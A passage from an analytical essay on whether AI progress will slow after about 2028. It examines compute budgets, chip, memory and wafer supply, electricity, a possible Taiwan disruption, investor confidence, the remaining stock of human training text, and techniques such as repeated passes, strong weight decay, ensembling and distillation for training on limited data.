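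Nesov then moved the date forward to 2045, accepting that budgets would not stay flat for two decades. The largest projects of the dot-com boom around 2000 cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the largest technology companies could spend about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If AI spending grew similarly after its own peak, it would add about 10% a year, and compute would grow about 1.55-fold a year.

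Another objection was that even 1.4-fold might be too high, because chip companies pay for research out of their sales. If sales levelled off, chips might improve more slowly. Nesov agreed that the slowdown would then be worse, but saw no clear sign that sales had been driving the recent improvement.

Even in the original version of the scenario, compute would still grow at about a fifth of its recent fivefold pace, which is not quite a stall. It would become one if chips also stopped getting much cheaper or if methods also improved more slowly. The scenario also assumes that AI produces no transformative advance before 2045, which Nesov did not particularly expect but could not rule out.

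### Actual costs and budgets in 2026

Nesov's forecast for the size of the 2026 system was accurate. Epoch AI projected that Abilene would reach the computing power of a million H100 chips in November 2026, and 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips equal 1.0 to 1.25 million H100s. The cost estimate was probably too low. A one-gigawatt AI data centre, roughly the size of Abilene, costs $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If costs grew from $38 billion at the same rate, they would reach about $210 billion in 2028 and $1.2 trillion in 2030.

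Budgets have risen even further above expectations. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, including $220 billion by Amazon. Amazon could therefore pay for a $210 billion system in 2028 with about one year of its present budget. But a $1.2 trillion system in 2030 would cost more than all four companies together are spending this year, so the higher budgets probably postpone the limit by only a year or two.

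Construction may be a tighter limit than money in 2028. The system projected for that year has the computing power of 15 million H100s. The largest site in Epoch AI's list for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have the power of 3.7 million. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that rate it would reach about 5 million by then. A developer could link several sites for one training run, but this gets harder with each added site. Nesov acknowledged in the comments that sites big enough for the 2028 system might not appear until 2029 to 2031.

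### A 2024 forecast of the limits to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a training run could use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030 if companies were willing to pay for it. That is 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's training used, and in line with fourfold growth a year. The study considered three limits besides the supply of training data.

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
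| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips for training | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Latency | Does not apply | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained in 2024 on 16,000 chips drawing 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected that by 2030 chips would be four times as energy-efficient, that calculating with lower-precision numbers would double that efficiency, and that runs would last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. For comparison, all US data centres used about 20 gigawatts on average in 2024.

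Latency, the delay while chips wait for one another, limits how fast a model can be trained. A model's layers run one after another, and the chips exchange results at each layer. This takes at least 110 microseconds per layer for every batch of text, however many chips there are. More chips allow larger batches, but beyond a certain size a larger batch hardly improves the training. Since only a limited number of batches fit into a nine-month training run, there is a limit to how much compute the run can use effectively. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it would reach this limit between about 2031 and 2033. Money alone would not remove the limit, though Epoch AI suggests that larger servers, different network layouts and models with fewer layers could all raise it.

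Two years later, the forecast looks about right or slightly low. If training compute had grown fourfold a year from the largest run of 2024, it would have reached about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, and Grok 4 used more than twice that. Compute now has to grow only threefold a year to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. The study projected that chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that new chips would get 44% faster each year, which together give annual growth of 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold. Epoch AI now finds that new AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between generations of chips. The study may have been wrong to project that power would limit growth before chips did, since the clearest shortages so far have been in chip components.

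### Larger projects take longer

Growth could slow even if investors remain willing to pay, because larger projects take longer to finish. Epoch AI estimates that renting chips takes almost no time and buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A data centre costing several billion dollars takes one to two years to build, and a very large one takes two to three. Investment of around $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years each. Each tenfold increase in scale therefore adds about a year to the time between planning a project and seeing what it earns. Investors who want to see those earnings before funding the next tenfold increase have to wait longer each time.

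When Epoch AI made this argument, OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of computing hardware, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the total would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. The longer waits add up from one step to the next and would delay this to around 2035. Growth over the decade would then average about 1.5-fold a year, roughly half the earlier pace on a logarithmic scale, which would be a serious slowdown but not a stall.

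So far, companies have avoided much of this delay by committing money before they see the returns. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, as Fitzgerald reports, more than four times its capital budget for the year. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Builders have also become faster, and the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But a company that orders early takes the risk that waiting would have avoided, so spending could fall more sharply later if the returns disappoint.

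### Packaging, memory and wafers

An AI chip needs three scarce components. Factories make the processor on advanced logic wafers. High-bandwidth memory, made of stacked DRAM chips, holds the model's parameters close to the processor. Advanced packaging connects the two on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Epoch AI found that in 2025, four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. Packaging and memory therefore limited AI chip production that year, while AI companies could still get plenty of logic capacity by outbidding makers of phones and PCs.

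The packaging shortage was brief. The same analysis estimates that TSMC, the main supplier, could package about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 70,000 two years later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) dates the worst of the shortage to late 2024 and early 2025. Memory then became the bottleneck, and that shortage will probably last through 2027. All three major suppliers have effectively sold out, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix. Both episodes suggest that a shortage of a single component lasts about one to three years, because high prices give suppliers a strong reason to expand.

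Logic wafers could be a more lasting problem. For new computing capacity to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, as it has recently, the area of silicon in AI chips would have to grow about 1.75-fold a year, with faster chips providing the rest. At that rate, AI would need the world's entire output of advanced wafers by about 2030, or sooner if phones and PCs kept a large share. After that, AI chip production could grow only as fast as wafer production. TSMC's total wafer capacity grew by only 8% a year from 2014 to 2023, while its capital spending grew by 15% a year. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that capacity could grow by 27% a year if that spending grew by 50% a year. If chips also got 40% faster each year, these rates would let new computing capacity grow 1.5-fold to 1.8-fold a year, a range that includes the commenter's guess of 1.56-fold.

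A shortage of chip factories would last for decades only if chipmakers kept deciding not to build enough of them. A new factory takes four to five years to build, so chipmakers could end even a severe shortage within a decade if they expected enough demand to repay the cost.

### How much of the world's compute frontier labs already use

The leading AI companies can still increase their computing power faster than the world's supply of chips grows, by taking a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's September median estimates add up to the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s, or 38% of the roughly 16 million in operation. Cloud customers, smaller developers and the systems that choose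 posts and advertisements on social media used much of the rest.

This reserve may last only a few years. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's compute and both rates continued, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. Their growth would then have to slow to the world's rate, or the world's rate would have to rise. Epoch AI calculates that to keep quadrupling compute then, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even as chips got cheaper. If spending started at $1 trillion in 2027 and the compute each dollar buys grew by 49% a year, spending would have to reach about $19 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of what the world economy now produces.

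If spending stopped rising, computing power would keep growing, and its growth would become slow only after several years. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of it was new. If the industry repeated that year's additions annually, without improving the chips or retiring any, the stock would grow by 67% in the first year, 40% in the second and 29% in the third. This is one reason Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop abruptly around 2029.

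### Electricity and political opposition

Power plants are cheap compared with the chips they supply. At 2024 prices, an H100 cost about $17,000 per kilowatt of power it needed, while a gas plant without carbon capture cost about $900 per kilowatt to build. Epoch AI calculated that if AI developers paid for all the plants themselves, their hardware costs would rise by about 20%, or by 40% in 2030, when a dollar's worth of chips will use more power.

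New power plants can take longer to connect than to build. Builders can finish a gas or solar plant in under two years, but a new plant in the United States waits about five years on average for a grid connection. A new transformer can take up to two years to arrive, and a transmission line takes about ten years. Companies can avoid some of the waiting by generating power on site or spreading a training run over several regions. Epoch AI reports that these methods have let the record for power capacity at a single site double every ten months since 2024.

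Electricity would still become a serious limit if power demand kept multiplying. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in each of the past two years, to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. After five more years of tripling, it would need about 460 gigawatts, almost as much as the United States generated on average in 2023. Even when the country built gas plants quickly, between 2000 and 2010, it added a net 250 gigawatts, or 25 gigawatts a year. A grid shortage could therefore slow AI for perhaps five to ten years, but not for twenty unless governments prevented utilities from building.

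Epoch AI warned in 2024 that politics and regulation could block or delay power plants, transmission lines and gas pipelines, though strong government support for AI could ease the problem. Electricity companies can also object, as two did when Amazon arranged to buy up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its data centres in Pennsylvania. They tried to limit the purchase to 300 megawatts, arguing that the deal avoided shared grid costs.

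A dispute or restriction in one place leaves companies free to build elsewhere. For instance, one planned site in the United Arab Emirates would have the computing power of 2 million H100s by 2028, according to Epoch AI. A ban covering many states or a whole country could last for decades, because a law, unlike a construction backlog, has no natural end date. But it would stall AI progress worldwide only if most other countries with enough money and electricity also passed bans.

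### A disruption in Taiwan

A war or blockade that cut off Taiwan would reduce the supply of new AI chips faster than any other cause discussed here. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced logic chips, according to Epoch AI. Most of that production is in Taiwan, and TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging. Samsung and Intel have competing processes but could replace only a small part of the lost output at first.

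Existing chips would keep working. Google assumes in its accounts that a server lasts six years, so developers could keep training models, though probably not models much larger than those they already had. Meanwhile, governments and companies would try to rebuild the industry elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that a new factory takes four to five years, assuming the builder can get the machines and people it needs. Rebuilding most of the world's capacity at once would take longer, since every project would compete for the same few suppliers, and many of the experienced engineers might be unable to leave Taiwan. Five to ten years seems a reasonable guess. The shortage could last longer if a wider war also damaged the economies that would have to pay for the rebuilding.

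### A loss of investor confidence

Capital spending can fall much faster than physical limits can appear, and the companies behind the boom are running out of their own cash. Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year, while their cash from operations grew by 23%. On these trends, spending would overtake cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026, which is roughly what happened. Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion that quarter, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. Microsoft's free cash flow of $18.6 billion was not enough to offset this.

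Investors reacted badly to some of these results. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13%, in the worst trading day in its history, even though revenue at Google's cloud business had more than doubled. Amazon's shares fell by about 7%. Microsoft's rose, and its chief financial officer said that demand still exceeded supply. Slower growth in Google's search business also worried investors, so the falls did not reflect concerns about AI alone. None of the companies cut its plans in response, and Fitzgerald expects the four to spend about $1 trillion in 2027.

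Lenders are still willing to cover the difference. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a computing project that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. The chip company Broadcom guarantees about $30 billion of that debt and would cover part of the losses if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest guaranteed portion pays 5.75% interest, while investors without the guarantee, who are also repaid last, receive 8.5%. The analysis concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. This is good evidence about a rising market, but in a falling one Broadcom would lose chip sales just as it had to pay for its customer's defaults, and other suppliers with similar arrangements could be in the same position.

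Investment booms tend to follow a cycle described by S&P Global (2026), in which companies keep investing until the next project no longer earns more than its financing costs, and investment then falls for a time. If that happened to AI, training compute might stop growing for several years. But the data centres and power connections would remain, chips would get cheaper, and any company with a profitable use for AI could start buying again, though from a lower level of spending. A crash alone would therefore be more likely to last years than decades.

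A ceiling on spending would last much longer, because it comes from the size of the economy. AI capital spending is approaching 1% of the world's economic output. At 70% growth a year, it would pass 10% in about 2031, and soon after that it could no longer grow much faster than the economy. Spending could level off sooner, depending on what AI earns. Nesov suggested that a company whose product is mildly useful to everyone might earn about $100 billion a year, while AI that does a substantial part of the world's work might earn tens of trillions. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion in February. If revenue levels off near the lower figure, investors will have little reason to pay for trillion-dollar systems, and budgets could stay roughly flat for decades.

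## How much human text is there, and when does it run out?

The public web holds roughly 100 trillion different tokens of text good enough to train on, and developers can use them about three times over. If training sets keep growing as fast as they did until 2024, the largest will need all of that text sometime between 2026 and 2032. The largest disclosed training sets contain 33 to 40 trillion tokens, so the text has probably not run out yet, though the best of it may have. The supply grows by at most about 10% a year, so demand would outgrow it even if training compute grew only 1.5-fold a year. A shortage of human text would therefore last for decades unless developers found something else to train on.

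### How Epoch AI estimated the stock

Many forecasts of when text will run out go back to one Epoch AI study, which exists in two versions, both titled *Will we run out of data?* The first version (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026. The second (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) used a revised method and put the date at around 2028.

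The 2024 estimate starts from the number of pages in Google's index. The team chose 100 words, from common to rare, measured the share of pages containing each one in a large web sample, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. For example, if a word appears on one page in 1,000 and Google reports 250 million results, the index has about 250 billion pages. The median estimate across the 100 words was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

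An average page has about 7,000 bytes of text, and a token is about 4 bytes, so a page holds about 1,750 tokens. Multiplying the central values gives about 440 trillion tokens. The study uses ranges instead of single values and estimates a total of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion.

Most of this is spam, boilerplate or duplicated text. Villalobos and colleagues assume that developers would keep between 10% and 40% of it after filtering. Keeping 20%, a middle value, would leave about 100 trillion tokens. Training on the same text several times also helps, and they count this as having two to five times as much text. A middle value of three gives the study's central estimate of about 300 trillion effective tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

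The team then estimated when training sets would reach that size. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and the largest training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in about three and a half years. The team combined this trend with a projection of how much text the expected growth in training compute would require, and got a median date of 2028 with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

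The date when human text runs out depends little on how much of it there is. Pablo Villalobos, the study's lead author, told Nature in December 2024 that ten times as much text would last only about three years longer. So even an estimate of the stock that is uncertain by a factor of ten can give a fairly narrow range of dates, as long as training sets keep growing at the same pace.

The stock of text hardly grows. Google's index has fluctuated over the past decade without a clear upward trend, even though the number of internet users rises by about 1.8% a year. One possible reason is that 2% to 16% of links stop working each year, so old pages disappear as new ones arrive. Google may also limit the size of its index to save money. The study assumes the stock grows by 0% to 10% a year.

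### Why the date moved to 2028

The 2022 study defined high-quality text mostly by its source: books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia, and web pages that had passed a filter such as reader votes. It estimated how much text existed in digitized books, papers and public code, and assumed that these would make up 30% to 50% of a good training set. This gave a total of about 9 trillion words, or 11 trillion tokens. It projected that lower-quality text would last until between 2030 and 2050.

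In 2023, researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could train a better model than hand-picked sources, which raised the estimated stock of high-quality text about fivefold. Others found that year that a model could train on the same text several times with little loss, which raised the effective stock by a further factor of two to five.

In a sense, the 2022 forecast came true on time, since Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens exceeded that study's estimate of all high-quality text. Developers could carry on because the estimate had left out most of the usable text. The 2024 estimate could be too low for a similar reason, since better filters keep finding useful text in pages that older ones rejected. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, describes a classifier that picks out factual knowledge from medium- to low-quality web pages.

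The estimate could also be too high if much of the text repeats the same ideas. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* suggested that twenty explanations of the Schrödinger equation may teach a model hardly more physics than ten. Another commenter replied that there are a huge number of rare things, some of which come up only once in a hundred billion tokens, so more text keeps helping with those even when it contains nothing new. The scaling law can't settle this disagreement because it assumes that all tokens are equally good, whereas developers tend to use their best text first.

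### Smaller models trained on more text

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter leaves out the cost of running the finished model. A model with half as many parameters costs about half as much to run. A developer that expects many customers may therefore overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more than 20 tokens per parameter.

The amount of text needed follows from the formula for training compute, C = 6ND. If r is the number of tokens per parameter, then N = D/r, and:

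D = √(rC/6)

Using five times as many tokens per parameter takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same compute. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on 214 tokens per parameter, about 11 times the number the rule recommends. The 8-billion-parameter version was trained on almost 100 times the recommended number.

Villalobos and colleagues also modelled how much overtraining would earn a developer the most money. They assumed that customers use more AI when its loss is lower and less when its price is higher. Depending on how strongly customers react, the most profitable amount of overtraining ranges from almost none to about 100-fold. At fivefold, which the researchers consider reasonable for the largest models, text would run out in 2027, a year earlier than in the main forecast. At 100-fold, it would have run out in 2025.

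### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models now use only a small fraction of their parameters on each token, which also increases the demand for text. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Its router picks 6 of 384 experts in each layer, so only 49 billion parameters, or 3%, are active on each token. Training compute depends on the active parameters, so DeepSeek gets a much larger model for the same compute.

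Mixture-of-experts models do best with more training tokens per active parameter than dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. This is probably because each expert learns only from the tokens that reach it. *Slowdown After 2028* cites measurements from January 2025 in which the best number of tokens per active parameter was about three times the dense figure with one parameter in eight active, and about six times with one in 32 active. Meta found that about 40 tokens per parameter, rather than 20, was best for its largest dense Llama 3 model. Multiplying 40 by six gives about 240 tokens per active parameter for a model with one in 32 active.

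A training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP shows how much this matters. Training compute would reach that level around mid-2028 if it kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's. The run would need:

- at 20 tokens per parameter, √(20 × 5 × 10^28 / 6) = 4.1 × 10^14, or about 400 trillion tokens
- at 240 tokens per active parameter, √(240 × 5 × 10^28 / 6) = 1.4 × 10^15, or about 1,400 trillion tokens

The lower figure is somewhat above Epoch AI's central estimate of the stock, but well within its interval. To reach the higher one, a developer with 100 trillion different tokens would have to train on each 14 times, which Nesov doubts would work well. Even a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which the essay predicted would be possible in 2026, would need 400 trillion tokens at the higher ratio. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contained only about 240 trillion tokens before filtering, according to an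 estimate covering pages collected up to 2023.

The figure of 240 is a rough extrapolation, since it multiplies results from two different experiments that used far less compute. It is also the best ratio only when text is plentiful. A developer short of text can train a larger model on the text it has, though this uses compute less efficiently. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that with 300 trillion tokens, this approach could bring as much improvement as a 100-fold increase in compute would with unlimited text. Achieving that improvement would take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, which they expected to sustain slowing progress in pretraining for three to six years before a plateau.

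### What developers have disclosed

The largest training sets disclosed in 2025 include 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The 2026 figures are no higher. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports 17.5 trillion for the main stage of pretraining. For two Korean models, *Motif 3* (2026) reports about 12.5 trillion and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 8.2 trillion.

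Developers use far more text than the old rule of 20 implies. V4-Pro's training took about 10^25 FLOP (6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion). For that much compute, the rule implies only 5.7 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek used almost six times as many. The AliceAI model has only about 3 billion active parameters and trained on almost 6,000 tokens for each of them.

But their training sets have not kept up with the earlier trend. If the largest had continued to grow 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, it would have reached about 86 trillion in 2026, more than twice the size of any of these. The reason may be a shortage of good text, or it may be that these developers have less computing power than the leading American companies. V4-Pro used about a fiftieth of Grok 4's training compute.

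The companies with the most compute mostly keep the size of their training sets secret, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 and Google for Gemini Ultra. Developers of open models usually give the size but say little about the contents. In *What Carries Forward?*, Ul Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documents for 41 open-model releases. Of these, 37 met the standard for disclosing the size of the data, but only three met it for subject matter and two for languages. DeepSeek's overall score fell from 6 to 3 out of 24 over successive releases.

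A published token count can also be a poor guide to the amount of human writing. Different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, give different counts for the same text. Motif's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with the other tokenizers its developers tried. Some of the text also comes from AI. The data released with *K2-Horizon* (2026) includes 5.3 terabytes of web and question-answering text and about 16 terabytes of worked solutions, rewritten text and other material meant to teach skills such as reasoning. If most of those 16 terabytes are synthetic, the total overstates the human text about fourfold.

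### Blocked sites, copyright and AI-written pages

Website owners have begun blocking crawlers, the programs that collect text for training. Nature reports that Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues studied the best and most-used web sources in three large datasets. The share of tokens closed to crawlers rose from less than 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024.

If training sets grew 2.4-fold a year, losing a third of the stock of text would make it run out only about half a year sooner. Blocking a crawler does not delete the copies that developers already have. Many site owners rely on robots.txt, a file that lists which pages crawlers may visit, but a crawler's operator can ignore it. The restrictions matter most for new writing and for new developers, who have no old copies.

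Copyright law has so far raised the price of text more than it has reduced the supply. In June 2025, William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled that Anthropic could legally train on books it had bought and scanned, but could not legally build a permanent library of pirated ones. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle the claims over pirated copies. Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same court, ruled for Meta in a similar case, but wrote that such training would often be illegal if authors could show it harmed the market for their work. Higher courts can overturn these rulings, and other countries have different laws.

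A book in one widely used collection has about 140,000 tokens on average. A trillion tokens would therefore cost about $21 billion at the higher price of $3,000 a book, or about $140 million plus scanning at the lower price of $20 for a printed copy. A company that can legally scan what it buys could easily afford the lower price, but if courts required a licence for every work, owners could charge much more or refuse.

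AI-written pages are a growing problem in the supply of new text. OpenAI said in 2024 that its models produced about 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. If the indexed web grows by at most 10% a year, it gains at most 51 trillion tokens. Most of OpenAI's output goes to private conversations and never reaches the web, but the comparison shows how easily AI-written text could exceed new human writing. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also finds that AI is greatly speeding up text production, while it remains unclear how far developers can use that text to train better models.

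DeepSeek filters out mass-produced and templated pages because training on them could make its models worse. Such filters probably catch crude spam more reliably than well-edited articles written with AI. Pages collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contain little AI-written text, so it mainly reduces the value of what the web adds each year.

### Private messages, books and new writing

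Private text is the largest reserve. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Facebook's three billion users write about 10 trillion tokens of posts and comments a year, or 100 trillion over a decade. Facebook receives 3.6% of web traffic. If other sites held text in proportion to their traffic, there would be about 3,000 trillion tokens in total. Starting from Reddit instead gives only 140 trillion, and the average over four platforms is 760 trillion, so the result could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Messaging apps may hold another 1,000 trillion. Meta's carried 100 billion messages a day in 2020, at four or five tokens each.

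Adding all this to a high estimate of the indexed web gives around 3,000 trillion tokens, which would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. But no developer could use most of the added text. Rival companies hold different parts of it, and WhatsApp encrypts its users' messages so that even Meta cannot read them. Training on private messages would also seriously violate privacy, and much of the text is small talk.

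Books contain better text but far less of it. Google estimated in 2010 that about 130 million different books existed. At 140,000 tokens each, they would total about 18 trillion tokens, just over half of DeepSeek's training set. The portion that is old, digitized and easy to use is much smaller. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on 140 billion tokens of historical text, counting about 2.6 passes through the collection. The collection therefore held about 54 billion tokens, one six-hundredth of DeepSeek's training set.

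New writing adds more training text in some fields than in others. GLM-5's developers collected newer copies of public code and more web pages containing code, which gave them 28% more unique code tokens than they had for their previous model. Companies could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, almost as much as all the good text on the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the wages would be hundreds of billions of dollars and did not consider this economical. It would also be hard to stop the writers from using AI.

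None of these sources grows as fast as demand. Demand for text grows as the square root of training compute, or about 2.2-fold a year when compute grows fivefold. If limited funding slowed compute growth to 1.5-fold a year, developers would still need 22% more text every year. Human writing that grew by 10% a year could match only a 21% annual increase in compute. If compute kept growing faster than 21% a year, a shortage of human text would get worse each year, unlike a shortage of chip factories.

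### Has the text already run out?

Several prominent people have said that human text has run out, or nearly has. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in December 2024 that AI had reached "peak data", because there is only one internet. Elon Musk said a month later that developers had used up practically all human knowledge during 2024. The Week's *All-powerful, ever-pervasive AI is running out of internet* reported that high-quality text could run out as soon as 2026, a forecast from the older Epoch AI study.

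A 2024 Nature article opened by claiming that AI researchers had nearly used up the internet, but its own figures imply they had used about 1% of the text there. It put training sets at tens of trillions of tokens and all the text on the internet at 3,100 trillion. The 1% figure understates how much of the usable text has been used, because the total includes private and worthless text. Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion tokens would be about 40% of the 100 trillion good tokens on the public web, if they were all different and all came from there. But the low end of Epoch AI's interval is an effective stock of 100 trillion tokens, or about 33 trillion different tokens used three times. If that estimate is right, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have already used about as much as there is.

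The narrower claim that the best text is running short is easier to defend. *Kimi K2* (2025), a report on a Chinese model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, gives the increasingly limited supply of high-quality human data as a reason to learn more from each token. This is better evidence than a forecast because the model's developers know what they could and could not find, though the report does not state how much good text was left.

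Musk's claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later progress. The company's pretraining loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, more than a year after the text had supposedly run out. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI found more human text, used more synthetic data or improved its methods.

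## What can developers train on once the text is used up?

Developers can train on the same text several times, spend more computation on each page, or have AI models rewrite it. They can also use video, records of people at work, and material that they pay experts to write. In small experiments, training on a text four times worked almost as well as training once on four times as much text. Rewriting and better training methods each multiplied the value of a text by up to about five. If large gains like these hold for the biggest models, they would meet the growing demand for text for about three years if training compute keeps growing at its recent rate, or for more than a decade if it grows only 1.5-fold a year. A shortage of text would therefore probably slow pretraining but not stall AI progress by itself.

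### Training on the same text again

Developers used to train most large language models on each page only once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues tested the effect of more passes in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They trained over 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion different tokens once, and another of the same size on 44 billion tokens four times. The second model had a quarter as much text, but its loss was only 0.5% higher.

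The value of further passes fades. The researchers fitted this formula to their results:

D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of tokens in the original text, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D' is the number of fresh tokens that would be equally useful. R* is a fitted constant of about 15, so each repeat is worth about a fifteenth less than the one before. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, 16 passes are worth 10.5 times, and further passes can never bring the total above 16 times. With 100 trillion good tokens on the public web, four passes would equal about 370 trillion fresh tokens. The 14 passes that Nesov doubted would work well would equal about 970 trillion.

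This formula overestimates the benefit of many passes over the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model repeatedly on 200 million tokens. Its loss on new text fell at first and then rose. The model was overfitting, meaning it memorized details of its training text that did not help with other text. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen this too, but left most of those runs out when fitting the formula.

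Some developers now choose to repeat good text even when they have other text available. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a mixture of about 23 trillion tokens, counting repeats, for the first phase of training. The mixture includes several passes through synthetic text and the best web pages, but leaves out large pools of medium-quality pages. The developers evidently expected the model to learn more from repeated good pages than from new medium-quality ones.

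Developers can also substitute computer code for prose. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code could double the effective amount of text, even on tests that involved only ordinary language. Most large developers already train on code, so they have made this gain.

### Spending more computation on each page

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get by training on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, about 1,400 books' worth. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that much text suits a model of only 10 million parameters, so all of these models could easily overfit.

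The first remedy was stronger weight decay, a standard technique that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. Parameters that encode a one-off detail shrink, while training keeps restoring those that encode a recurring pattern. For the largest models, the best setting was about 30 times the usual one. With that setting, bigger models kept improving instead of overfitting.

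The second remedy was an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions the researchers averaged. Each model trained on the same text but started from different random settings and processed the text in a different order. The models therefore made partly different mistakes, which tended to cancel out. Three 300-million-parameter models together beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

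Xu and colleagues tested adding another technique to strong weight decay. Alongside ordinary training, they hid random tokens from the model and had it predict the next token anyway, so it could rely less on memorized details. The table shows the gain from each method as how many times more text a model would need to match it.

| Method | Models | Different tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | One with 1.4 billion parameters | 200 million | 2.1 times |
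| Strong weight decay and ensembling | Five with 1.4 billion parameters each | 200 million | 3.75 times |
| Strong weight decay and ensembling | Estimated limit for endlessly many, endlessly large models | 200 million | 5.2 times |
| Hidden tokens, added to strong weight decay | Estimated limit, from models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters | 200 to 400 million | A further 1.3 times |

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation to run as one. Kim and colleagues avoided this through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others. They used eight 300-million-parameter models, with a combined loss of 3.32, to generate new text, then trained a single model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model trained the ordinary way, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. Distillation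 helped even when the new text came from a single model no larger than the one being trained, which matters for the leading developers because they have no stronger model to copy.

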